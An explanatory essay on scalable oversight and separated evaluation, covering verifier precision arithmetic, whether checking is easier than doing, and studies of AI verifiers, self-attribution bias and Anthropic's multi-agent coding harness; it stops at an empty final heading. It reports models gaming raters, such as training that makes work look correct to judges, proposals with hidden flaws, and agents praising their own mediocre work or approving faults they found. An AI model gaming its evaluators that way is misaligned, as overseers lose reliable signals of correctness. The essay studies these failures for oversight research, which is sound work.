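# Scalable oversight through separated evaluation: can outside checking keep AI-generated work reliable as models improve?

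## What separated evaluation is and the argument for it

In separated evaluation, one AI system produces work and something else decides whether to keep it. The most familiar example is in software. A programmer asks a language model to fix a bug, and the model changes the code. A test suite runs the changed program and reports failures, and a second model reads the change and lists the defects it finds. A person then reviews all of this and approves the change or sends it back.

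OpenAI works in roughly this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that the company trained to review code and that checks every pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) inside OpenAI. The reviewer can open the rest of the codebase and run code, whereas earlier tools mostly had access to only the changed lines. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding model, Codex, writes without human help, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. People decide whether to accept the work.

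The generator is the system that produces the candidate work, here the coding model. The evaluator is whatever judges that work, which may be a model, a program, a person or some combination. A verifier is an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, such as a test suite but not a reviewer that writes comments. Selection means keeping some outputs and discarding others based on the evaluator's verdict.

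Selection has three common uses. The simplest is filtering, as in the example above, where the evaluator stops bad work before anyone relies on it. The second is best-of-N sampling, in which the generator attempts the same task N times and the evaluator picks one attempt. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a standard form, in which a model scores each solution and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The third, which is closely related, is resampling until an attempt passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, report that some researchers hoped resampling would let weak models match strong ones.

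The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high reward, so an evaluator's verdict can serve as the reward. Developers also use verdicts to decide which outputs go into a model's training data. An evaluator's mistakes have longer consequences in training than in filtering, where a mistake might let through one faulty program. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that accepting a wrong answer in training reinforces the behaviour that produced it, and rejecting a right answer penalises correct behaviour.

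### Where scalable oversight came from

Separated evaluation belongs to a wider research problem called scalable oversight. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues proposed that the robot see its true reward, based on this kind of careful inspection, on only a fraction of its attempts and learn which quick signals predict it, and under what conditions.

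A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a system could learn complex tasks from a small amount of human feedback. People without special expertise compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the system learned its goal from their preferences. It learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and it learned some complex new behaviours from about an hour of human time. Researchers later applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, and that people could have labelled every episode by hand.

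At that scale, the price of human ratings is hardly an obstacle, and the main difficulty became the raters' competence. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to supply reliable labels, rewards or critiques even after models reach broadly human-level performance. They give the example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed posts, and a rater with no medical training may be unable to tell which of these an answer draws on. More time does not help much if the rater lacks the knowledge. Bowman and colleagues also tested a simplified version of an experiment Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, in which non-experts work with a model's help and experts grade the result afterwards.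 Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the term in its current sense, to mean that weaker but trustworthy people or systems supervise stronger ones.

Training on human ratings also changes which mistakes remain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such training optimises a model's work to look correct to its judges, so the surviving errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They conclude that approval no longer indicates correctness on work without clear criteria, where human judgement is also systematically flawed.

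There are at least two reasons to want more than a human rating alone: raters may not know enough, and models learn what raters miss. Separated evaluation tries to supplement the rating with tests that execute the work, models that look for faults, and procedures that combine these with a person's judgement. How much this helps depends partly on how often the evaluator is wrong.

### What an accepted output is worth

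Two rates describe a verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts; one minus the FPR is the true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Someone who uses the accepted work wants to know a different quantity, the share of accepted outputs that are in fact correct. This is the precision after selection, and it depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. If p is the share of candidates that are correct before any selection, then

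precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR).

The numerator counts correct outputs that pass, and the denominator counts everything that passes.

A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 might be given 1,000 candidates to check. If half are correct, it accepts 450 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.90. If only 1% are correct, the same verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, and precision falls to 9/108, or about 0.08. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here, so it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 1 to 11. To restore a precision of 0.90 on the second batch with the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.001, a hundredth of its original value.

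Drawing more samples does not get around this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of success for a system that draws N samples on a task and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. It is the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample:

success = precision × (1 − (1−s)^N), where s = p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR.

As N grows, the second factor approaches one, so the success rate cannot exceed the precision. When one candidate in a hundred is correct, s is 0.108. Ten samples then give a success rate of 5.7%, a hundred give 8.3%, and further samples add almost nothing. There is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred samples is correct, yet the system usually submits a wrong answer.

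A developer can often trade one error rate against the other by making the evaluator stricter, and the right setting depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues want the automated checks in training to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that these checks will raise false alarms. For the reviewer that programmers see, they chose the opposite setting and let some bugs pass, on the ground that people stop using a tool that wastes their attention. (They call this favouring precision over recall, but their "precision" is the share of the reviewer's complaints that are justified, which is a different quantity from precision after selection.)

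In this formula, a more capable generator has a higher p on any given task, which raises precision even if the evaluator stays the same. But people tend to give more capable generators harder tasks, on which p may be low again. The evaluator's two error rates can also vary from task to task, as they do in Iyengar's model. Whether accepted work stays reliable therefore depends on how those error rates change as the work gets harder and the generator gets better.

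### The case in five premises

Advocates of separated evaluation want to conclude that an organisation can rely on work from a generator it does not trust, because the evaluator will stop the bad work. The case for this, drawn from several writers, rests on five premises.

1. Checking is easier than doing, and it stays easier as models improve. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), gives the example of a sudoku, which takes long to solve and moments to check, and of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Preparation can widen the difference: once someone has written thorough tests for a programming problem, checking each new solution is quick. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason specific to code, that writing a correct change often requires a broad search while refuting a faulty one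 usually takes a few well-aimed checks. Leike extended the principle to systems more capable than today's. If evaluation is easier than generation, he argued in his 2022 essay, then people with AI assistance have an advantage over generators of similar intelligence, and they can use it to produce training signals for harder and harder tasks.

2. The evaluator's errors differ from the generator's. A faulty output gets through only if the generator makes a mistake and the evaluator misses that particular mistake. Suppose that the generator errs on a tenth of its tasks and that the evaluator misses a tenth of errors, with no tendency to miss the ones this generator makes. One output in a hundred is then both wrong and accepted. A generator that grades itself offers no such protection. Anthropic, in a 2026 engineering post on coding agents that run for hours, reports that agents confidently praised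 their own work when a human observer would have found it mediocre. A separate evaluator model was lenient at first too, but the engineer found it far easier to tune that model towards scepticism than to make the generator critical of its own work. Tests that execute the program, and people, can add checks whose mistakes have other causes.

3. Selecting hard on the verdict still selects for quality. Best-of-N sampling and training both favour whatever the evaluator scores highest, sometimes out of a very large number of attempts. This selection pressure takes the evaluator well away from the ordinary outputs on which its makers may have measured its error rates. The premise is that a very high score still means very good work. Wei's example in its favour is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions, checks them and optimises the score relentlessly, and that has produced several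 innovations in mathematics and in operations. One problem of the type it handles is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Every gain in the score there is a gain in the thing the mathematician is after.

4. What the evaluator checks is what the user wants. For the hexagons this is trivially so, since the size of the outer hexagon is the whole goal. In most work somebody has to translate a wish into a test, a scoring guide or a formal specification, and the premise is that nothing important gets lost on the way. The Qwen Team call this property faithfulness. Careful translation can go further than one might expect, even in matters of taste. In Anthropic's post, the engineer did not ask the evaluator whether a web page was beautiful. He wrote out criteria, among them whether the design felt like a coherent whole and whether it showed deliberate choices or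 only default components, and he calibrated the evaluator on examples with detailed scores until its judgements agreed with his own.

5. There is enough checking capacity. The evaluator has to reach every output that someone will rely on, and where the scheme includes a person, the person has to keep up as well. In a talk on OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described scalable oversight in just these terms: people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Advocates expect the extra capacity to come from two places. Automated evaluators can take on volumes that no human team could, and by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. The other source is the human time that automation frees. Leike's plan for research on AI safety was that models would do most of the generating, so that researchers could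 put their own hours into evaluation.

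## Whether checking stays easier than doing

The premise that checking is easier than doing combines a claim about effort with a claim about reliability. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) separates the two in its definition of a verifier. Judging a candidate must take far less effort than producing one, and the verifier's acceptances must track the truth. The verifier must also withstand a generator trained to fool it, which premise 3 covers. Wei's term, asymmetry of verification, is mainly about effort. The generation-verification gap is about reliability. It is the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. A system can have a wide gap and still be a poor judge. If it answers one question in ten correctly and judges six answers in ten correctly, the gap is 50 percentage points, but a coin toss would judge five in ten correctly.

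### Problems with a quick, exact check

The clearest cases come from number theory. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but verifying that somebody has found them takes a split second. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out this difference and notes that the security of the internet depends on it. Digital signatures work similarly. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone can use the published key to check that a signature belongs to a document, but forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of searching.

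Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can serve as a generator by testing one candidate after another until something passes. A sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9^50 possible fillings, or about 5 × 10^47, but checking one only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid such a search.

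These checks are attractive for oversight because they work equally well however capable the generator is. Multiplying the factors would expose a wrong factorisation whether it came from a schoolchild or a superhuman mathematician, and the checker need not understand how the generator found the factors. For problems of this kind, checking remains easier than doing even as models improve. The dispute is over how much other work resembles them.

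### Leike's extension to research

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about supervising models on work that people cannot judge unaided, Leike calls it a general principle that checking is easier than doing across many domains. Besides P and NP, he mentions that spectators who could never play a sport well can see who is winning, and that buyers can choose the best smartphone without being able to build one. He allows for exceptions, such as handwritten signatures, since writing your own is easier than working out whether a scribble is yours. (A member of the audience replied that digital signatures are easier to check than to produce.) Leike says the important question is whether the principle fails for the work we are interested in. He claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

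This matters a great deal because Leike wants models to do the alignment research. He imagines tasks arranged in levels. The lowest level contains tasks a person can judge reliably alone. The next contains tasks a person can judge with help from a model trained only on the lowest level, such as a model that points out possible bugs in a large codebase. Alignment research at this second level would have no flaws that people could confirm once someone pointed them out.

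Leike argues that research is easier to check than to do because researchers can convince each other of new ideas. If judging an alignment idea were as hard as having it, a researcher with a good idea could convince only people who had already thought of it, and everyone else would have to arrive at it separately. This is a decent argument that following an idea is easier than inventing it, but it is weak evidence about how often readers accept wrong ideas, since a mistaken but persuasive idea spreads the same way. It also draws on experience with human authors, most of whom are trying to be right. Leike himself notes that training would give a model an incentive to write proposals that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw that is hard to find. He also considers it an open problem to tell which level a given proposal belongs to, and therefore when to trust the assistant's help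 with it.

The everyday examples are easier to check than research for another reason. The rules of a sport define winning, and a smartphone buyer is the authority on which phone she prefers. But she cannot tell in the shop whether the phone's software has a security hole. A claim that a training method will keep a model safe in untested situations seems more like the security hole than the choice of phone. Leike concedes a similar difficulty in public affairs, where he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

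### Wentworth's halting program

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the claim that checking is easier than solving in NP covers only problems that are already easy to check.

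His counterexample comes from outside that class. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Anyone can do this with a single line that prints a word. The matching verification task is to determine whether a given program halts, and no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The standard proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever", so the algorithm would be wrong about that program in either case.

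The same difficulty arises with less contrived programs. A short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is false. Running the program does not settle whether it halts, because an observer who has waited a year cannot tell whether it will stop later.

The example shows that checking can be harder than doing, and it gives one reason why. The generator has to produce only one object and can pick an easy one, while the verifier has to handle any object it is given. Many properties that people want from AI work raise the same problem. Software is secure only if no input lets an attacker in, and a plan is safe only if it goes well in every circumstance that might arise.

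Delegating such work may still be feasible despite the halting example, because a client can reject work that is too hard to check. If a contractor delivers a program that may or may not halt, the client can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This client accepts a low true positive rate to get a false positive rate near zero, and loses little as long as simple programs will do the job. The contractor could also supply a maximum number of steps, which the client could check by running the program for that long. The equivalent in alignment research would be to accept only proposals that readers can easily see are sound, but nobody knows whether enough useful proposals are like that.

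Sending work back also fails when a program seems certain to halt but does not. Defenders of the premise that checking is easier than doing reply that it also holds for the flaw, which may be hard to find but is easy for others to confirm once found. This is a strong reply in software, where anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. But somebody has to find the vulnerability first, and a search that finds nothing proves little. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes doing economic theory by having one AI model try to break what another proposes, makes this point about its own method. A verifier that fails to break a claim has only failed to refute it on the attempts made, and a simulation run with one set of random numbers can confirm something that is true only for that set. Peer review has the same limit. Reviewing a paper is much easier than writing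 one, partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, regards verifying solutions as generally easy, and that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between their views on AI. If verification is easy, then delegation is generally workable. Both sides can give everyday examples, but examples don't provide an error rate, and one can be measured for the models that now do much of the checking.

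### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used each of 15 language models as both a generator and a verifier. Fourteen were open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions, drawn from 12 benchmarks, included 2,347 mathematics problems (from school arithmetic to olympiad level), 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language. Each had a known correct answer, which the verifiers did not see. A verifier read the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

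Every model answered every question 64 times. A model's pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct, measured how capable it was, and the average pass rate of all the models on a question measured how easy the question was. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers to each question, four right and four wrong where there were enough of each.

As problems got easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found from the verifiers' written reasoning that they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. In one problem, Alice and Bob have bags of balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and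 the question is how likely the two bags are to match at the end. A small Qwen model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 and marked the solution wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained such an error in the verifier's own solution.

If a question has a single right answer, any checker able to solve it can check a proposed answer by solving the question and comparing the two answers, so checking is never harder than doing. This doesn't help a checker that can't solve the question, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

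Verifiers missed more wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the pattern is not due to strong models failing only on harder problems.

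One of their cases shows how this happens. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Both numbers are odd in 25 of the 36 combinations, and both are 2 in one more, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then counted the odd sums as even too and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case of two 2s, reasoned consistently from there and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution as logically sound, even though it had worked out the correct answer when checking Llama's.

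In a sample of almost 99,000 wrong solutions, the share with surface errors such as self-contradiction or bad arithmetic fell as the generators got stronger. A language model classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the fall in detection. The key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it than when a weak model does, so a verifier that accepts the strong model's answer may be right. Zhou and colleagues checked for correct answers written in a different form, but that check would not reveal a wrong key. Even so, the decline in surface errors is a separate reason to expect strong models' mistakes to be harder to spot.

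Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers, but the benefit depended heavily on difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, on which guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own pass rate. On hard problems, it levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics and hardly changed in the other two areas. Some verifiers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems, which can happen when there are only three possible answers. A verifier that always reaches the same wrong answer rejects every correct solution and accepts about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25. On very easy problems, two models that both solved nearly everything could differ by 0.1 as verifiers, so a model that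 could solve a problem did not always spot other models' mistakes on it.

These patterns carried over to filtering. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Filtering helped generators of weak to middling ability most. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. The small verifier was nearly as good on the easiest and hardest problems and on the work of strong generators, but mainly because GPT-4o helped little in those cases, where both verifiers added 10 points or less.

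Checking did at least take less effort than answering. When the small model Qwen3-4B answered those 181 problems and GPT-4o checked its work, 95.4% of the accepted answers were correct, against 95.2% when GPT-4o answered alone. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens (word fragments) per problem as the checker and 482 as the author. But Qwen3-4B was right on 93.8% of the problems with no checker, so checking did not add much.

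Zhou and colleagues published their study in September 2025, and the models they used are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. They repeated parts of the study with Qwen3-235B and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, and again found that stronger generators' errors were harder to catch. Unlike the others, the reasoning models got better at rejecting wrong answers as problems became easier. No one appears to have directly replicated the study on 2026 models.

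The nearest recent evidence comes from a different task, writing programs that check the work of AI agents. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, came first, but no model came close to perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. All the models' programs leaned towards rejection, accepting between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejecting between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. The models in the older study instead accepted most correct answers and let many wrong ones through. Better models have evidently not solved checking, but this result does not show whether a 2026 model that reads another model's solution still misses more of the mistakes when the author is a stronger model.

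### What falling detection does to accepted work

This table applies the precision formula to hypothetical numbers. In each row, the verifier judges 1,000 candidates and accepts 90% of the correct ones.

| Generator | Correct before checking | Errors caught | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 60% | 720 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
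| Strong, on harder tasks | 0.50 | 60% | 450 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Accepted work from the weak and strong generators has the same precision. Acceptance multiplies the weak generator's odds of being correct by 9, as in the earlier example, but multiplies the strong generator's odds by only 2.25 (0.9/0.4), raising them from 4:1 to 9:1. The user of the strong generator gets more correct work from the same number of attempts, but the accepted work is no more reliable than the weak generator's, and its remaining errors are hard for the verifier to detect.

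The bottom row is more worrying because people give better models harder work. If the strong generator is right only half the time on its new tasks and its errors stay as hard to catch, nearly a third of what the verifier accepts is wrong. Harder tasks would probably also lower the true positive rate, and if it dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, precision would fall to 0.64.

Some measured rates are worse than these. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions and accepted the other 83%. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1/0.83, or 1.2. It rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions, for which the same calculation gives at most 3.1.

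### Recalling facts and recognising them

A gap between checking and doing can also appear outside problems that take reasoning. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap in *The Future of Facts*. The computational gap exists because searching for an answer takes more computation than checking it, as with factoring. The aesthetic gap lets people recognise great prose they could never write. They studied the third kind, the factual gap, which resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

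Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The training text contained no questions. At intervals they asked each model to supply the missing item ("What is the cure for…?") and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Every model learned to judge the facts before it learned to recall them, and for a while it could judge a fact well above chance while almost never producing it. The gap usually closed with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but judgement declined more slowly, so the gap reopened.

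Judgement was worse when a fact changed. After training on a new answer, the models gave it when asked the open question, but they still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one, so a checker of this kind would approve outdated work. The training text had not marked the old answer as false, and real-world updates seldom do.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether newer commercial models behave in the same way, asking OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall results nor judge whether a given result was correct for events with little coverage, and could do both for well-covered events. For events in between, they were better at judging results than recalling them. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it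 accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

The averages over all three kinds of fact need more care, because random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, but not half of the open questions about a share price. The right-hand column below shows the calculated score a model would get as a judge if it knew only the facts it could recall and guessed at random on the rest.

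| Model | Recalls correctly | Judges correctly | Knows what it recalls, guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The match is close for every model except the smallest, GPT 5.4 nano, which has the widest gap in the table (0.39) but judges statements less accurately than chance. So the average gaps, as they stand, are no evidence that these models recognise more than they can recall. The training experiments are better evidence, and so are the 2013 basketball scores, where GPT 5.4 judged 84% of statements correctly, compared with the 75% this arithmetic would predict. Letting GPT 5.4 reason for longer did not help much. It accepted 90% of true statements instead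 of 82%, but it rejected 61% of false ones instead of 64%, and its recall did not change.

Davidson and colleagues cite two exceptions to the usual pattern, in which models judge answers better than they produce them. Song and colleagues found no gap between the two abilities for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suspect that those models had seen the facts often enough for recall to catch up with judgement. West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce things better than they can judge them. Davidson and colleagues think this paradox concerns a different class of task from factual recall, and why the gap is reversed there remains an open question.

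### When the asymmetry holds

Checking is most reliably easier than doing when an exact check already exists and is easy to run, but few tasks come with one. Usually somebody has to write the check, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that writing a specification is generation, even though applying it is judgement. It cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles (the part of a test that states the expected result) than at telling which oracles were correct. Creative work allows only approximate judgements of quality, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* claims only that selection raises the expected quality of the output.

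When there is no exact check, reliable checking depends heavily on what the checker knows, and more so as the work gets harder. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. A checker can know somewhat less than the author and still be useful, as the models in training were when they recognised facts they could not yet recall. Below some level of knowledge, its verdicts add nothing. On hard problems, even the best verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested gained little from their greater capability.

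The kind of error matters even when the checker knows enough, as it did with the primes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect false citations. The three models for which it compares sources of error caught at least 92% of the citations designed to fool them, but only 66% to 73% of those that GPT-5.1 had made up. Leike met the same problem when he tested reviewers on summaries with flaws that people had inserted, and he conceded that such flaws are often not very hard to find.

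A verifier's score on planted or borrowed errors can therefore greatly overstate its ability to catch the generator's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes, partly from Zhou and colleagues' results, that measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong work requires using the generator's own mistakes. A developer who switches to a better generator would then have to measure the verifier again, and would need to identify which of the new outputs are wrong without relying on the verifier.

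## Separate judges and independent errors

The case for separated evaluation also depends on the evaluator making different errors from the generator. Developers try to ensure this by keeping the evaluator separate, but "separate" can mean at least four things.

An evaluator can be separated from the generator in four ways, each of which removes a different failure. It can be the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. It can be a different model. It can have its own access to the facts, so that it runs the program or reads the sales figures instead of relying on the generator's account. It can also have a separate training incentive, meaning its training never rewarded it for approving this generator's work.

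| What is separate | Failure it removes | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Leniency that comes from seeing the work's history or its label as the model's own | Gaps in the model's knowledge, which are the same in every session |
| Model | Gaps peculiar to the generator | Gaps that both models have |
| Access to the facts | Trust in a false or mistaken report | Measuring the wrong thing |
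| Training incentive | A learned habit of approving | Honest ignorance |

One evaluator can have several of these. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, has both its own access to the facts and its own training.

Separate incentives go back at least to the 2017 work on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues, in which one model scored behaviour and another learned to behave. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites that work as an early case of separating generator from evaluator. The scoring model learned only from people's choices, so giving high scores earned it no reward. If a developer instead rewarded a single model whenever its work passed its own check, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to approve everything. Separate incentives are also the hardest kind of separation to test from outside, because an AI company's customers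 don't control how it trains its models.

### What a new session changes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests how models rate identical work when only its apparent author changes. Models rated the work as more correct and less harmful when the conversation presented it as their own. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and then judged whether the fixes were correct. Ratings rose more for poor work than for good work, which made them worse at telling successes from failures. A developer could correct for a uniform increase by raising the pass mark, but not for one that is larger for poor work. Letting the models reason before rating the work did not remove the bias. The bias was weaker and less consistent on open-ended questions.

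If the label and the conversation cause the leniency, then a new session that contains only the finished work should remove it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed every piece under several conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. A review in a new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the review in a new session.

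The first version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over the single self-review. Song later found that this advantage came from the first of three runs, and that the records of one self-review run were unreliable. The corrected version omits the claim.

Since the errors were planted, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. A study by Tsui, which Song cites, comes closer to testing this. On average, its 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside. A new session might help with those errors, but not with mistakes that come from training, because a model that has learned a wrong date will have the same wrong date in every session.

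### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, the source of the observation about self-praise, describes a system that uses separate sessions and gives the evaluator its own access to the facts. Every role is filled by a model from the same family, Claude.

A planner first turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one of those would spread to everything built on it. The generator then builds the application one feature at a time. Before writing code for each feature, it proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

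When the generator hands over its work, the evaluator opens the running application with a browser-control tool and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and database. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its fixed minimum, the stage fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

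Agreeing on the criteria beforehand stops the generator from redefining success to fit what it has built. But the generator also drafts those criteria, so it has some influence over the standard its work must meet. If the generator and evaluator both overlook a requirement when agreeing on the criteria, the evaluator may never test for it.

The engineer compared this system with a single agent by asking each for a program to make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the full system cost over 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because of a broken connection in the code that was not visible on the screen. In the full system's version, the engineer could move a character and play, although he got stuck behind a wall that was too high to jump.

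This is one engineer's comparison, without repeated runs or statistics. It also changed several things at once, since the full system had a planner, a specification with 16 features and a far larger budget. Twenty attempts by the single agent would have cost about the same, and one of them might have produced a working game. The engineer later removed parts of the system one at a time and judged that the planner and evaluator were both still useful, but he gives no measurements.

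His account of the evaluator's failures is probably more informative than the comparison. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, it missed some bugs in deeply nested features. So using a separate session was not enough to make the evaluator strict. It also took tuning by someone who could recognise the faults, and nobody could do that for work that no one can judge.

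When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and ran the evaluator only after the build. On tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, the evaluator was now an unnecessary expense. This fits the precision formula, because a filter can improve little when nearly all the work is already correct. The evaluator still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. It was less useful for judging the music itself, since Claude cannot hear.

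### When the answer is not in the text

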